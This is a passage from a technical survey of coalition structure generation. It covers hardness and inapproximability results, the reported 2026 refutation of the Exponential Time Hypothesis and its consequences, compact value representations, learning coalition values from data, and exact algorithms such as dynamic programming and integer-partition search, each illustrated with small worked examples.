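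The search covers 0.44% of all coalition structures for 10 agents but only about a millionth of a percent for 20. Even so, the number of structures it must examine doubles with each added agent, from 512 for 10 agents to 524,288 for 20. The earlier algorithms for arbitrary values that Sandholm and colleagues knew of examined fewer structures than this, so their results could be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

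A solver can avoid this limit only if it knows something about the values in advance. For example, if merging coalitions never lowers their total value, the grand coalition is optimal and the solver doesn't need any values. If the solver has a list of every coalition worth more than 0, reading the list amounts to seeing all the coalitions.

### Why a guaranteed share is also hard to reach

With a short list of values, then, the obstacle is computing time. A natural response is to give up on the optimum and ask for a guaranteed share of it. For combinatorial assignment, Präntare and colleagues proved that this is also hard. Let k be the number of values on the list. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a fraction

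$$\frac{1}{k^{1-\varepsilon}}$$

of the optimum, for any ε > 0. When no value is negative, a trivial rule already guarantees 1/k: carry out the single most valuable entry on the list and ignore the rest. This works because the optimum adds up at most k entries. In the worst case, a fast algorithm therefore can't guarantee much more than the trivial rule.

The proof is a reduction from the weighted independent set problem. The input to that problem is a graph, which is a set of points called vertices with lines called edges between some of them. Each vertex has a weight, and the goal is to choose vertices with the highest total weight such that no edge joins two of them. Präntare and colleagues turn each edge into an agent and each vertex into a task. The value of assigning a coalition to a task is the weight of the task's vertex if the coalition consists of exactly the agents whose edges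 meet at that vertex, and zero otherwise.

For example, a graph with vertices a, b and c, weights 3, 4 and 3, and edges a–b and b–c becomes a problem with two agents, one for each edge, and three tasks, one for each vertex. Task b is worth 4 if it gets both agents. Task a is worth 3 if it gets only agent a–b, and task c is worth 3 if it gets only agent b–c. The best assignment assigns agent a–b to task a and agent b–c to task c, for a total of 6, which is also the weight of the best independent set, {a, c}.

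The two problems match in general because an edge can go to only one of its ends. If an edge joins two vertices, their tasks can't both get all the edges they need, so the vertices whose tasks are completed always form an independent set. Conversely, given any independent set, we can assign each of its vertices all its edges. Any remaining edge has both ends outside the set, so it can go to either one without affecting the tasks already completed. The resulting assignment is worth at least as much as the independent set.

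Each vertex contributes one value to the list, so k is also the number of vertices. An algorithm that guaranteed some fraction of the best assignment would guarantee the same fraction of the best independent set. Earlier work showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 1/k¹⁻ᵋ of the best independent set unless P = NP. This limit is compatible with a guarantee of 1/n for n agents, because a graph with k vertices can have up to k(k − 1)/2 edges, so n can be much larger than k.

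Sandholm and colleagues reported the same limit for the original problem in 1999, under the somewhat stronger assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms either.

In these hard cases, unusually, a coalition with one agent too few or too many earns nothing. In many practical problems, such a coalition would still earn something. Präntare and colleagues note that several important restricted cases are easier to approximate or solve. One is the generalised assignment problem, where each task has a limited capacity and each agent's contribution doesn't depend on its partners. The theorem also doesn't apply to the exact cover problems above, although they are NP-hard. When no coalition on the list has more than three members, repeatedly choosing the most valuable one that doesn't overlap those already chosen guarantees at least a third of the optimal value.

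But restricting the list so that the theorem no longer applies doesn't always help much. In 1999, Sandholm and colleagues judged the known guarantees for several restricted kinds of list too weak to matter in practice.

### What the 2026 complexity results change

If P ≠ NP, an NP-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but its running time could still fall anywhere in a wide range of slower ones. To narrow that range, researchers often assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every clause in a list holds, where each clause joins three variables or their negations by "or". The hypothesis is that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

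In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, apart from a polynomial factor, is

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, posted that month on Computational Complexity, that the strong version of the hypothesis is also false. Lower bounds that relied on either hypothesis are no longer supported, although they may still be true. One of them was that set cover, the problem of covering n elements with as few listed sets as possible, takes time exponential in n.

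This section's results don't depend on these hypotheses. The NP-hardness and inapproximability proofs need only P ≠ NP, which is still unproven, and the query limit needs no assumption.

The new algorithms are also far from practical use. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) examines a family it calls grid algorithms and estimates that none of them offers any advantage on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables.

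*Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (Chen, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) uses OpenAI's result to obtain an algorithm for exact cover. Its running time has the same form, with the number of variables replaced by r, the number of sets on the list. Here r is the number of listed coalitions, not the number of agents. The algorithm counts the ways to divide all the agents into listed coalitions, but it doesn't look for the division with the highest total value. For lists of ordinary length, older methods are still better. The best earlier bound for deciding whether an exact cover exists was 1.1674ʳ, which is about 2²² for 100 sets. The new formula gives about 2¹⁰⁶ for the same number of sets, even if its unknown constant is 1.

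Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing the refuted hypothesis with an older, weaker one that Stearns and Hunt published in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) time for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. Many of the old lower bounds still hold under this assumption, with a slightly smaller exponent. One is for a version of 3-SAT without negations in which exactly one variable in each clause must be true. This is the same problem as exact cover where each element belongs to three sets, with the variables as the listed sets and the clauses as the elements. If the 1990 hypothesis holds, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues therefore can't be improved to 2^(r^(1−ε)).

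The number of agents is usually the more important measure, and the refutation has settled little about how running time grows with it. A list of triples over 30 agents can have 4,060 entries, so a running time slightly below exponential in the length of the list is far worse than 2³⁰. Known algorithms for set cover take about 2ⁿ steps for n elements, and the set cover conjecture is that no algorithm takes (2 − ε)ⁿ for any fixed ε > 0. According to *Nearly Optimal Time Bounds for k-Path in Hypergraphs* (2018), an exact cover algorithm that beat 2ⁿ by such a margin would give a set cover algorithm that did so too. *Link the Set Cover Conjecture to SETH*, a web page on the problem last checked in August 2026, lists the conjecture as open and notes that no one had derived it from the strong version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or the strong version from it. The refutation of the strong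 hypothesis therefore doesn't refute the conjecture.

The obvious translation of these problems into 3-SAT doesn't help. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems whose solutions assign a partner or a parent to each of n vertices. The obvious translation uses on the order of n log n variables, too many for the new algorithms to run in subexponential time. The natural description of a coalition structure has the same difficulty, because it must specify a group for each of n agents.

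Faster algorithms are known when all the sets are small. For sets of at most k elements, *An algorithm for k-set cover* (2026) gives a running time close to 2^((1−1/k)n) when k is large, so the saving over 2ⁿ shrinks as the sets grow. According to the same paper, Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture, a general statement about how efficiently algebraic computations can be done, would give a time of 1.89ⁿ for any fixed k. But that conjecture also implies that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes roughly n² operations. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that the true exponent is 9/4, so the general conjecture is false. This doesn't prove the set cover conjecture, since a good enough bound for one particular computation would still refute it.

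### Does hardness favour learning?

Präntare and colleagues turn to heuristics without a guarantee because, by their theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees good solutions to every assignment problem. They also describe the theorem as further motivation for machine learning. Hardness is a reasonable motivation for using heuristics, but additional premises are needed to justify using learned ones.

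A trained neural network that runs in polynomial time is a polynomial-time algorithm, so the theorem applies to it as it does to a hand-written program. Unless P = NP, there are value lists on which it does badly, however good its training was. The theorem concerns a single program for inputs of every size, so it doesn't rule out training a separate network for each size with unlimited training time. Ruling that out takes a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, though most complexity theorists accept that one too. The query limit applies even to separately trained networks. In a four-agent game, a network that makes no random choices and always skips one of the fifteen values can't guarantee any share of the optimum.

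Worst-case results don't describe how a solver performs on the problems that arise in practice. Suppose there are 30 agents and only one coalition is worth anything. If it is equally likely to be any of the 1,073,741,823 possible coalitions, past cases don't help predict the next one, and every solver has to check about half a billion coalitions on average to find it. If the valuable coalition always consists of agent 1 and at most two others, only 436 candidates remain, and a program can learn this from past cases. The program's advantage depends entirely on that pattern, so if next month's valuable coalition doesn't include agent 1, it won't be among the 436 candidates the program searches.

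A person who noticed the pattern could also write the rule by hand, and an exact solver might be quick on such problems without any training. Fortnow similarly points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if ordinary 3-SAT solvers and neural networks both work well on the problems people care about. NP-hardness therefore doesn't favour learned heuristics over hand-made ones. The argument for learning has to be that the problems met in practice are alike, and that training exploits the similarity better or with less work than an expert or an exact solver would. Präntare and colleagues do argue along these lines. They point out that writing a good heuristic by hand takes expert knowledge and a lot of tuning, which someone has to repeat for each new type of problem. Experiments are needed to tell whether training takes less work and finds better solutions.

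Learning can also assist an exact algorithm instead of replacing it. *Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (Belova, Dementiev and Sagunov, 2026) proposes a general way to add learned predictions to a family of exact algorithms for NP-hard problems. The predictions are meant to shorten the running time, and the aim is still an exact solution.

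## Where the values come from: short formulas and estimates from data

For large groups, a full table of coalition values is too long to write down. A formula or set of rules that needs far fewer numbers can replace it, as can estimates based on how past coalitions performed. Elkind and colleagues point out, by a counting argument, that no notation can describe every game with n agents in a number of bits polynomial in n, even if all values are 0 or 1. Each of the formulas below is therefore short for only some value functions.

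### Weights on pairs

In an induced subgraph game, the agents are the points of a graph, and each pair of agents i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, which may be negative. A coalition is worth the sum of the weights inside it:

$$v(C) = \sum_{i,j \in C,\; i<j} w_{ij}.$$

Thirty agents need only 435 weights, one for each pair. Each agent can also have a fixed value. These values add the same total to every coalition structure, so they don't affect which one is best.

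In one example, four agents are each worth 2 alone. The weight is 3 for agents 1 and 2, 2 for agents 1 and 3, 2 for agents 2 and 4, −4 for agents 3 and 4, and 0 for the other pairs. All four together are worth 11. Separating agents 3 and 4 avoids the −4, but it also loses one of the positive weights, which link 3 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 4. The best partitions, {1,2,3},{4} and {1,2,4},{3}, lose a weight of 2 and are each worth 13.

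If no weight is negative, the grand coalition is always optimal. With negative weights, the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even if the weights are small whole numbers. Aziz and de Keijzer proved this in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, starting from the maximum cut problem, which asks for a division of a graph's points into two sides with as much weight as possible on the edges between them. They reverse the sign of every weight, so that a good structure separates strongly linked points. With only negative weights, every agent would do best alone, so Aziz and de Keijzer add two agents that have large positive weights with all the others and a much larger negative weight with each other. The best structure then has two coalitions, each containing one of the added agents, and these coalitions are the two sides of the maximum cut.

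The conflict in the four-agent example arises because its edges form a cycle. On a tree, which has no cycles, one can delete every negative edge and group the agents that remain connected. This collects every positive weight and no negative one. *Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games* (2011) shows that the problem also stays tractable on graphs of bounded treewidth, which are close to trees in a precise sense. But *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* proves the problem NP-complete on graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges. That paper allows only connected coalitions, but with pair weights the restriction makes no difference, since splitting a coalition into its connected parts leaves the total unchanged.

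### Rules for larger groups

Pair weights can't represent effects that occur only when three agents are in the same coalition. In the four-agent example from the first section, the only pair weights that fit the values of the single agents and pairs are 3 for {1,2}, 2 for {1,3} and {2,4}, −1 for {3,4} and 0 for the other pairs. These weights give a value of 11 for {1,2,3} and 14 for the grand coalition, but the true values are 8 and 10.

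Marginal contribution nets remove this limit. Such a net is a list of rules. A basic rule r names a set Pᵣ of agents who must be present, a set Nᵣ of agents who must be absent, and a value ϑᵣ. A coalition earns the values of all the rules whose conditions it meets:

$$v(C) = \sum_{r:\; P_r \subseteq C,\; N_r \cap C = \emptyset} \vartheta_r.$$

A pair weight is a rule with two required agents. We can fix the example by keeping the four single values and the four non-zero pair weights as rules, then adding rules with value −3 for {1,2,3} and {1,2,4} and rules with value 1 for {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}. These twelve rules reproduce all fifteen values. Rules can describe any value function, but an irregular one may need almost as many rules as there are coalitions.

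Finding the best structure remains NP-hard. The exact cover problems of the previous section need just one rule per listed triple: these three agents and nobody else, for a value of 1. Elkind and colleagues describe a method by Ohta and others that searches over rules instead of coalitions. It uses only rules that have a positive value and require at least one agent, and these are enough for any game without negative values. Take three rules for four agents:

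- agents 1 and 2 together earn 5
- agents 2 and 3 together earn 4
- agents 3 and 4 together, without agent 1, earn 6

Any two of these rules can apply together, but not all three. The rules for {1,2} and {2,3} together put agents 1, 2 and 3 in one coalition, and the rule for {3,4} doesn't apply to a coalition that contains agent 1. The best selection is the two rules worth 5 and 6, which both apply when the agents split into {1,2} and {3,4}, for a total of 11. Ohta and colleagues write this choice as an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each rule and constraints that track chains of rules linked by shared agents. The program's size depends on the number of rules, not on the 2ⁿ possible coalitions, but solving it can still take exponential time.

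### Agents of a few types

Often many agents are interchangeable. If there are T types and a coalition contains cₜ agents of type t, its value depends only on these counts:

$$v(C) = g(c_1, \dots, c_T).$$

For a team of two doctors and two nurses, eight values replace fifteen:

| | No nurse | One nurse | Two nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doctor | – | 1 | 2 |
| One doctor | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Two doctors | 3 | 7 | 9 |

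To find the best structure, let f(a₁, …, a_T) be the highest total that a₁ agents of type 1, a₂ of type 2 and so on can earn. With no agents left, f is 0. Otherwise one tries every possible make-up b = (b₁, …, b_T) for one coalition and adds the best total for the remaining agents:

$$f(a) = \max_{0 \ne b \le a} \{\, g(b) + f(a-b) \,\}.$$

One doctor and one nurse earn 5 together and a total of 3 apart, so f(1,1) = 5. Dividing the whole team into two mixed pairs earns 10, which is more than the grand coalition's 9 and more than any other division earns. With 30 agents, ten of each of three types, there are 1,330 values, and the calculation takes fewer than 300,000 comparisons. Without types, it would take 206 trillion steps.

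Aziz and de Keijzer proved that this method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of types. They state the theorem for games in which adding an agent never lowers a coalition's value. The calculation doesn't need that condition, and Elkind and colleagues omit it. But with n agents and T types, the running time grows like n^(2T), so the method loses its advantage when there are many types.

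The planner also has to know the types in advance. Aziz and de Keijzer showed that discovering them by asking for coalition values can take close to 2ⁿ queries, even with only two types. In their construction, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains more than half the agents and 0 otherwise, except for one hidden coalition of exactly half the agents, which is worth 1. Its members are one type and the remaining agents are the other. With 20 agents there are 184,756 coalitions of ten, so finding the hidden one takes about 92,000 queries on average. In practice, the types have to come from something visible, such as job titles. Aziz and de Keijzer's example is a rescue operation with firefighters, police officers and medics.

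Even n + 1 numbers can be enough to make the problem hard. In a weighted voting game, each agent has a weight, and a coalition is worth 1 if its total weight reaches a quota and 0 otherwise. The best structure has as many coalitions that reach the quota as possible. Suppose the quota is 10 and the weights are 9, 9, 1 and 1. Filling coalitions in that order puts the two 9s together, so only one coalition reaches the quota, but pairing each 9 with a 1 gives two. Aziz and de Keijzer proved that filling coalitions in this way always achieves at least half of the optimum, and that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. If the weights add up to exactly twice the quota, guaranteeing more than half would mean deciding whether they can be split into two sets of equal total weight, which is NP-hard. If there are only a few distinct weights, there are only a few types of agent,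 and the problem is easy again.

### Learning values from past coalitions

When nobody knows the formula or its numbers, they have to come from data. Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, use a standard definition of learning called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The learner sees coalitions S₁, …, Sₘ, drawn independently from some distribution D, along with their values. It knows that v belongs to a certain class, such as the induced subgraph games. It must return an estimate v̂ from that class such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the samples,

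$$\Pr_{S \sim D}\left[\hat v(S) \neq v(S)\right] < \varepsilon.$$

The learning is efficient if the number of samples and the running time are polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ. *Learning Coalition Structures with Games* (Xu, Ling and Fang, 2024) studies a different problem, which is to infer which coalitions already exist from how agents play specially designed games.

Pair weights are easy to learn because each observation is a linear equation. If agents 1, 2 and 3 earn 5 together, then w₁₂ + w₁₃ + w₂₃ = 5, and the learner solves the system of equations from all the observations. Together, the results of Balcan and colleagues and those of Aziz and de Keijzer show that a class of games can be easy to learn but hard to optimise, or the reverse. In the network flow games in the table, each agent controls a pipe, and a coalition's value is the largest flow its pipes can carry from a source to a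 destination.

| Value function | Learning it from samples | Finding the best structure once it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Pair weights | Efficient | NP-hard if weights can be negative |
| Weighted voting | Efficient | NP-hard |
| Network flow | Intractable in general | Trivial: the grand coalition is optimal |
| Marginal contribution nets | Intractable | NP-hard |

The intractability results depend on standard complexity assumptions and apply to learners that must return a function from the same class. For network flow, these results don't matter to a planner, who can choose the grand coalition without knowing any pipe's capacity.

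The PAC guarantee covers only coalitions like those in the sample. Suppose a company has observed every agent and every pair in the four-agent example, but no larger team. It fits pair weights that match its data exactly. The resulting formula values the grand coalition at 14, more than any other structure, so an exact solver chooses it. But the grand coalition is actually worth 10, and the best structure is worth 12. Observing a single team of three would have shown that pair weights don't fit.

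A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities after each observation. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier developed this approach for coalition formation from 2004 on. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (Majumdar, 2026) describes how agents in their work repeatedly form coalitions, observe noisy payoffs and update their beliefs about what potential partners can do. Suppose an agent thinks a new partner is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and joint work succeeds 80% of the time with a skilled partner and 40% with an unskilled one. After one success, the probability that the partner is skilled rises from 50% to about 67%, and after a second it rises to 80%.

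Unlike the PAC learner, these agents choose which coalitions to observe. Trying an unfamiliar partner may give a worse result now but can lead to better coalitions later, so the agents have to weigh the two. Majumdar notes that such models usually deal with fairly few coalitions and aim more for stable coalitions than for the highest total value.

### A model with few profitable coalitions

Majumdar considers a planner who sees only the total payoff of each past episode, such as a day's work, and knows which coalitions were active. There are m candidate coalitions. Let xₜⱼ be 1 if coalition j was active in episode t and 0 otherwise, and let θⱼ be its unknown value. The total payoff is

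$$Y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{m} x_{tj}\,\theta_j + \text{noise}.$$

The central assumption is sparsity, meaning that only K of the m values are nonzero, with K much smaller than m. Majumdar analyses two ways to estimate these values. The greedy method repeatedly adds the coalition whose activity best matches the payoff not yet explained, then refits the values of all coalitions chosen so far. The lasso fits all m values at once but penalises the sum of their absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to zero. An exact solver then finds the best structure for the estimated values.

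Majumdar's theorems state that, with high probability, the greedy method leads to an optimal structure, and the lasso to one whose shortfall is at most proportional to σK√(log m / T), where σ measures the noise and T is the number of episodes. They need strong assumptions:

- The list of candidates contains every profitable coalition.
- Payoffs add up across coalitions, and the noise averages zero and rarely takes extreme values.
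- Episodes are independent and follow the same distribution, with a limited number of active coalitions in each.
- No two candidates are active together too often.
- For the greedy method, K is known and every profitable coalition is valuable enough to stand out from the noise.

The limit on joint activity is hard to meet when each episode is a complete coalition structure. The joint activity of two candidates is the number of episodes in which both were active, divided by the square root of the product of their separate counts. The greedy method needs this ratio to stay below 1/(2K − 1) for every pair, where K is the number of profitable coalitions. If four agents form each of their fifteen coalition structures equally often, {1,2} appears in two structures, {3,4} appears in two, and both appear together in one, so their ratio is 1/2. This exceeds the limit, which is 1/3 for two profitable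 coalitions and lower for more.

Majumdar's proof also needs more episodes than the paper states. It requires certain averages to be accurate to within about 1/K, where K is the number of profitable coalitions, and their errors after T episodes shrink only like √(log m / T). T therefore has to grow like K² log m, rather than K log m as Majumdar claims. For ten profitable coalitions, that is ten times as many episodes, ignoring constants.

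Majumdar also argues that both methods beat simple averaging, which credits each active coalition with the whole payoff of the episode. For the lasso, the argument requires √(K/T) to be much larger than K√(log m / T), but it is smaller. The claimed minimum loss from averaging also counts estimation errors as lost value, although a planner with wrong estimates can still pick the best structure. The paper contains no experiments that could settle the comparison. It gives a clear model of learning from total payoffs, but it does not yet give a reason to prefer these methods in practice.

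### Why a small average error is not enough

A solver that looks for the highest total is drawn to coalitions whose values are overestimated. Suppose 20 agents have estimated values with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The average size of an error is only 0.8σ. But there are m = 1,048,575 coalitions, and the largest of m such errors is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m} \approx 5.3\,\sigma.$$

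This approximation is slightly higher than the true average, which is about 4.9σ. Majumdar's bound on the noise across m candidates grows at the same rate, √(log m).

These extreme errors can hide a large real advantage. There are 524,287 ways to split the 20 agents into two coalitions. Suppose one split is truly worth 4σ more than each of the others, which are all equally good. Each split's estimated total contains two errors, one per coalition. Among so many splits, the largest combined overestimate is about 6.7σ, so some ordinary split usually appears better than the best one. The solver then picks that split, though its apparent advantage is only estimation error. There are trillions of structures with more than two coalitions, and their totals contain more errors.

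In practice, errors in estimated coalition values are rarely independent. With pair weights, 20 agents have only 190 weights, so different coalitions share the same errors and there are fewer chances for an extreme error. The solver will still tend to group agents whose pair weights are too high.

To guarantee a good result, one needs a limit on the error of every coalition, not on the average. Suppose every estimated value is within η of the true one. A structure has at most n coalitions, so its estimated total is within nη of its true total. Let CS* be the best structure and CS′ the one that looks best. Then CS* may look up to nη worse than it is and CS′ up to nη better, which gives

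$$V(CS^*) - V(CS') \le 2n\eta.$$

Bayesian estimates reduce the problem by pulling extreme observations back towards the values expected beforehand. If true values vary as much as the noise does, a coalition observed once at 10 above the expected value is estimated at only 5 above it. If the prior probabilities are right, the chosen structure is worth, on average, what the planner expects, though it may not be the best one. New observations of the chosen coalitions also give an unbiased check, because the errors that led to their selection don't affect the new data.

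### Functions that can be learned but not optimised from samples

Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015), in *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, proved that even a very accurate learned model of set values may lack the information a planner needs to choose a good set. Their problem is to find the single most valuable set of at most k elements, given only sampled sets and their values. Their main theorem concerns coverage functions, where each element covers some items and a set is worth the total weight of the items it covers, counting each item once. Cameras that watch overlapping areas are an example.

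Balkanski and colleagues showed that no algorithm can guarantee any constant fraction of the optimum for coverage functions from polynomially many samples, whatever distribution the samples come from. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, because the samples don't contain the necessary information. Polynomially many samples are still enough to estimate a coverage function to within any fixed percentage on most sets drawn from the same distribution. A program that can query the value of any set instead can find one worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best.

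The proof uses one good group of k elements hidden among several bad groups of the same size. A small sampled set contains only a few elements from each group, and a few good elements are worth the same as a few bad ones. A large sampled set contains many "masking" elements, which already cover everything that the good and bad ones would. The samples therefore don't reveal which group is good, although all k good elements together are worth far more than k bad ones. A learner can be accurate on the sampled sets without knowing the value of the good group.

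Learning the function accurately everywhere avoids this failure. Balkanski and colleagues proved that if the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± 1/n² for every set, choosing elements greedily again achieves about 63% of the optimum for coverage functions. But if every set is worth as much as its best single element, samples are enough to find an optimal set even when they aren't enough to learn the function everywhere.

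The theorem doesn't carry over directly to coalition structures. Coverage functions are subadditive, like the sensor values in the section on applications, so leaving every agent alone is optimal and a planner can find the optimum without data. The theorem does apply to some combinatorial assignment problems. Suppose one task can take at most k agents and its value is a coverage function of the agents assigned to it, while a second task is worth nothing. Choosing agents for the first task is then the problem Balkanski and colleagues studied.

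The previous section's example of 30 agents with a single valuable coalition is a simpler demonstration that accurate predictions of coalition values may not be enough to find the best coalition structure. A learner that hasn't seen the valuable coalition and predicts 0 everywhere is right about all the others, but a planner can't use its estimates to find the best structure. This example is weaker than the theorem because letting the planner choose which coalitions to observe would hardly help.

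## Exact algorithms and how far they reach

The best exact algorithms solve problems with 20 agents within seconds, so a learned method for problems of that size has to be faster to be worth training. Exact algorithms also supply the optimal values that researchers need to calculate optimality ratios. Most of them start from a full table of coalition values, since an algorithm that ignores even one coalition of unknown value can't guarantee anything about the quality of its solution.

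### Dynamic programming

Let f(C) be the highest total that the agents in C can earn, whether they stay together or divide. For a single agent, f(C) = v(C). For a larger coalition,

$$f(C) = \max\left\{\, v(C),\; \max_{\emptyset \neq C' \subsetneq C} \left[ f(C') + f(C \setminus C') \right] \right\}.$$

The formula works because any division of C into several coalitions can be cut into two parts. In the best division, each part must be divided in the best way, since improving one part would improve the whole. The algorithm goes through the coalitions from smallest to largest, so it has already computed f for both parts of every split. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* credits the method to Yeh, who published it in 1986, and to Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad, who developed nearly the same one for auctions in 1995.

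In the four-agent example from the first section, each agent alone is worth 2. The other values of f are:

| Coalition | Together | Best split | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| {1,3} | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| {2,4} | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| {1,4} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {2,3} | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| {3,4} | 3 | {3} and {4}: 4 | 4 |
| {1,2,3} | 8 | {1,2} and {3}: 9 | 9 |
| {1,2,4} | 8 | {1,2} and {4}: 9 | 9 |
| {1,3,4} | 8 | {1,3} and {4}: 8 | 8 |
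| {2,3,4} | 8 | {2,4} and {3}: 8 | 8 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 10 | {1,3} and {2,4}: 12 | **12** |

The algorithm also records the best split of each coalition. Here it splits the grand coalition into {1,3} and {2,4}, finds that neither pair gains by splitting further, and returns that structure.

In any split of a coalition C, each agent is in the first part, in the second part, or outside C, which gives the 3ⁿ steps mentioned earlier. Swapping the two parts gives the same split, so a program that skips these duplicates needs only about half as many steps. Rahwan and colleagues give the exact number as (3ⁿ − 1)/2, which is 40 for four agents (15 coalition values and 25 splits). They report that the algorithm takes hours to partition 30 agents on a desktop computer. Its running time does not depend on the coalition values, and it produces no solution until it finishes.

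### Which splits can be skipped

The run above finds the structure {1,2},{3},{4}, worth 11, three times, once each by splitting {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} and {3,4}. A faster version, improved dynamic programming (IDP), avoids much of this repetition. Any structure with three or more coalitions can be reached by separating its two smallest coalitions last. Together, those two contain at most two thirds of the agents, so the algorithm never has to split a coalition larger than that, except the grand coalition. It can also skip a split of a coalition C if the larger part has more members than there are agents outside C.

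With four agents, this rule removes all 12 splits of the triples, leaving 13 of the 25 total. The triples keep their original value of 8, and the grand coalition still reaches 12 by splitting into {1,3} and {2,4}. With 25 agents, IDP performs 38.7% of the original operations.

A second version, ODP, decides individually whether to keep each split and performs only about a third of the original operations. It keeps exactly one split for each structure with two coalitions and one for each structure with three. No version of this method can use fewer, because each two-coalition structure needs its own split of the grand coalition, and each three-coalition structure needs a further split. The two parts of that further split, together with the agents left over, determine the structure, so two different three-coalition structures can't share the same one.

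ODP's running time still grows like 3ⁿ. Björklund, Husfeldt and Koivisto reduced this to about 2ⁿ for small whole-number values in *Set partitioning via inclusion–exclusion* (2009). The idea is to count the structures of each total value instead of comparing splits. Represent each coalition C by the term y^|C| z^v(C), and let g_X be the sum of these terms for all coalitions whose members belong to the set X. For structures with k coalitions, compute

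$$\sum_{X \subseteq A} (-1)^{n-|X|}\, g_X(y,z)^k.$$

The alternating signs cancel every combination of k coalitions that leaves out an agent. A remaining combination whose sizes add up to n must contain every agent exactly once, so the coefficient of yⁿzʷ counts the structures worth w, in every order of their coalitions. If agents 1 and 2 were the only agents, the expression for k = 2 would be

$$(2yz^2 + y^2z^7)^2 - 2(yz^2)^2.$$

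The coefficient of y² is 2z⁴ because {1},{2} can be ordered in two ways and is worth 4. The optimum is the highest w with a non-zero count for some k.

Larger values make these expressions longer, so the method loses its advantage when values have many digits. Even with small values it is slow, because it packs the counts into numbers with hundreds or thousands of digits and then multiplies those numbers. According to Rahwan and colleagues' survey, its running time grows in practice at about 6ⁿ. It would need several months for 15 agents, while ODP takes 0.01 seconds.

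### Searching by coalition sizes

The integer partition (IP) algorithm uses coalition values to avoid most of the work. It groups the structures by the sizes of their coalitions and calculates an upper bound for each group by adding, for each coalition, the highest value for its size. In the four-agent example, the highest value is 2 for a single agent, 7 for a pair, 8 for a triple and 10 for all four.

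| Sizes | Structures | Average value | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3, 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 2 | 3 | 10 | 14 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |

The bound of 14 for two pairs is too high because it counts {1,2} twice, but no structure in the group can exceed it. IP can also compute a group's exact average value without listing any structures, by adding the average coalition values for the sizes in the group. The best structure in a group is worth at least the group's average, so the optimum here is at least 10. IP can therefore discard the structure with four single agents before it starts searching.

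IP then searches the group with the highest bound, the two pairs. Choosing {1,2} leaves {3,4}, for a total of 10, and choosing {1,3} leaves {2,4}, for 12. Choosing {1,4}, worth 4, can't lead to more than 4 + 7 = 11, so IP abandons that choice without completing it, a technique called branch and bound. IP also discards all six structures with one pair and two single agents, because their upper bound is 11, and the remaining groups, because their bounds are lower still. IP has proved that 12 is optimal after completing two of the fifteen structures.

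The number of groups grows much more slowly than the number of structures. With 24 agents, there are 1,575 groups and about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ structures. IP is also an anytime algorithm, meaning that it can stop at any point and return a valid solution. If the search above stopped after the first structure, worth 10, that structure would still be guaranteed to achieve at least 71% of the optimum, because the upper bound is 14.

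In the worst case, IP may have to build every structure, which takes up to about nⁿ steps, far more than dynamic programming, but in practice it is usually much faster. In tests with 27 agents, it found the optimum in 0.175% of the time that IDP needed.

### Combining the two methods

In 2008, Rahwan and colleagues combined IDP with IP. IDP first calculates f for all coalitions of up to m agents. IP then uses f(C) in place of v(C) for those coalitions, so searching one group also covers the structures formed by splitting its small coalitions. With 25 agents, the combination took 28% of IP's time and 0.3% of IDP's.

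The best choice of m depended heavily on the values. In tests with 20 agents, reported in *A Hybrid Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Michalak and Jennings, 2012), calculating f for all coalitions of up to six agents took only 0.05 seconds, but on some kinds of values it made the whole search slower by orders of magnitude. The search slowed because f(C) is never lower than v(C) and is often higher, so using f raises the upper bounds and IP can abandon fewer choices.

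They solved this by running the two methods side by side. Once IDP finds that agents 3 and 4 earn 4 apart but only 3 together, IP can abandon every structure that contains {3,4}. IP also abandons a partial structure if the agents placed so far could earn more when divided differently, since it can't then be part of an optimal structure. IP keeps the original values in its bounds, so they stay tight. It also starts with the groups that IDP would reach last, which lets IDP stop earlier. On four of the six kinds of values they tested, the new combination was faster than the old one with the best possible m, and it came close on the other two.

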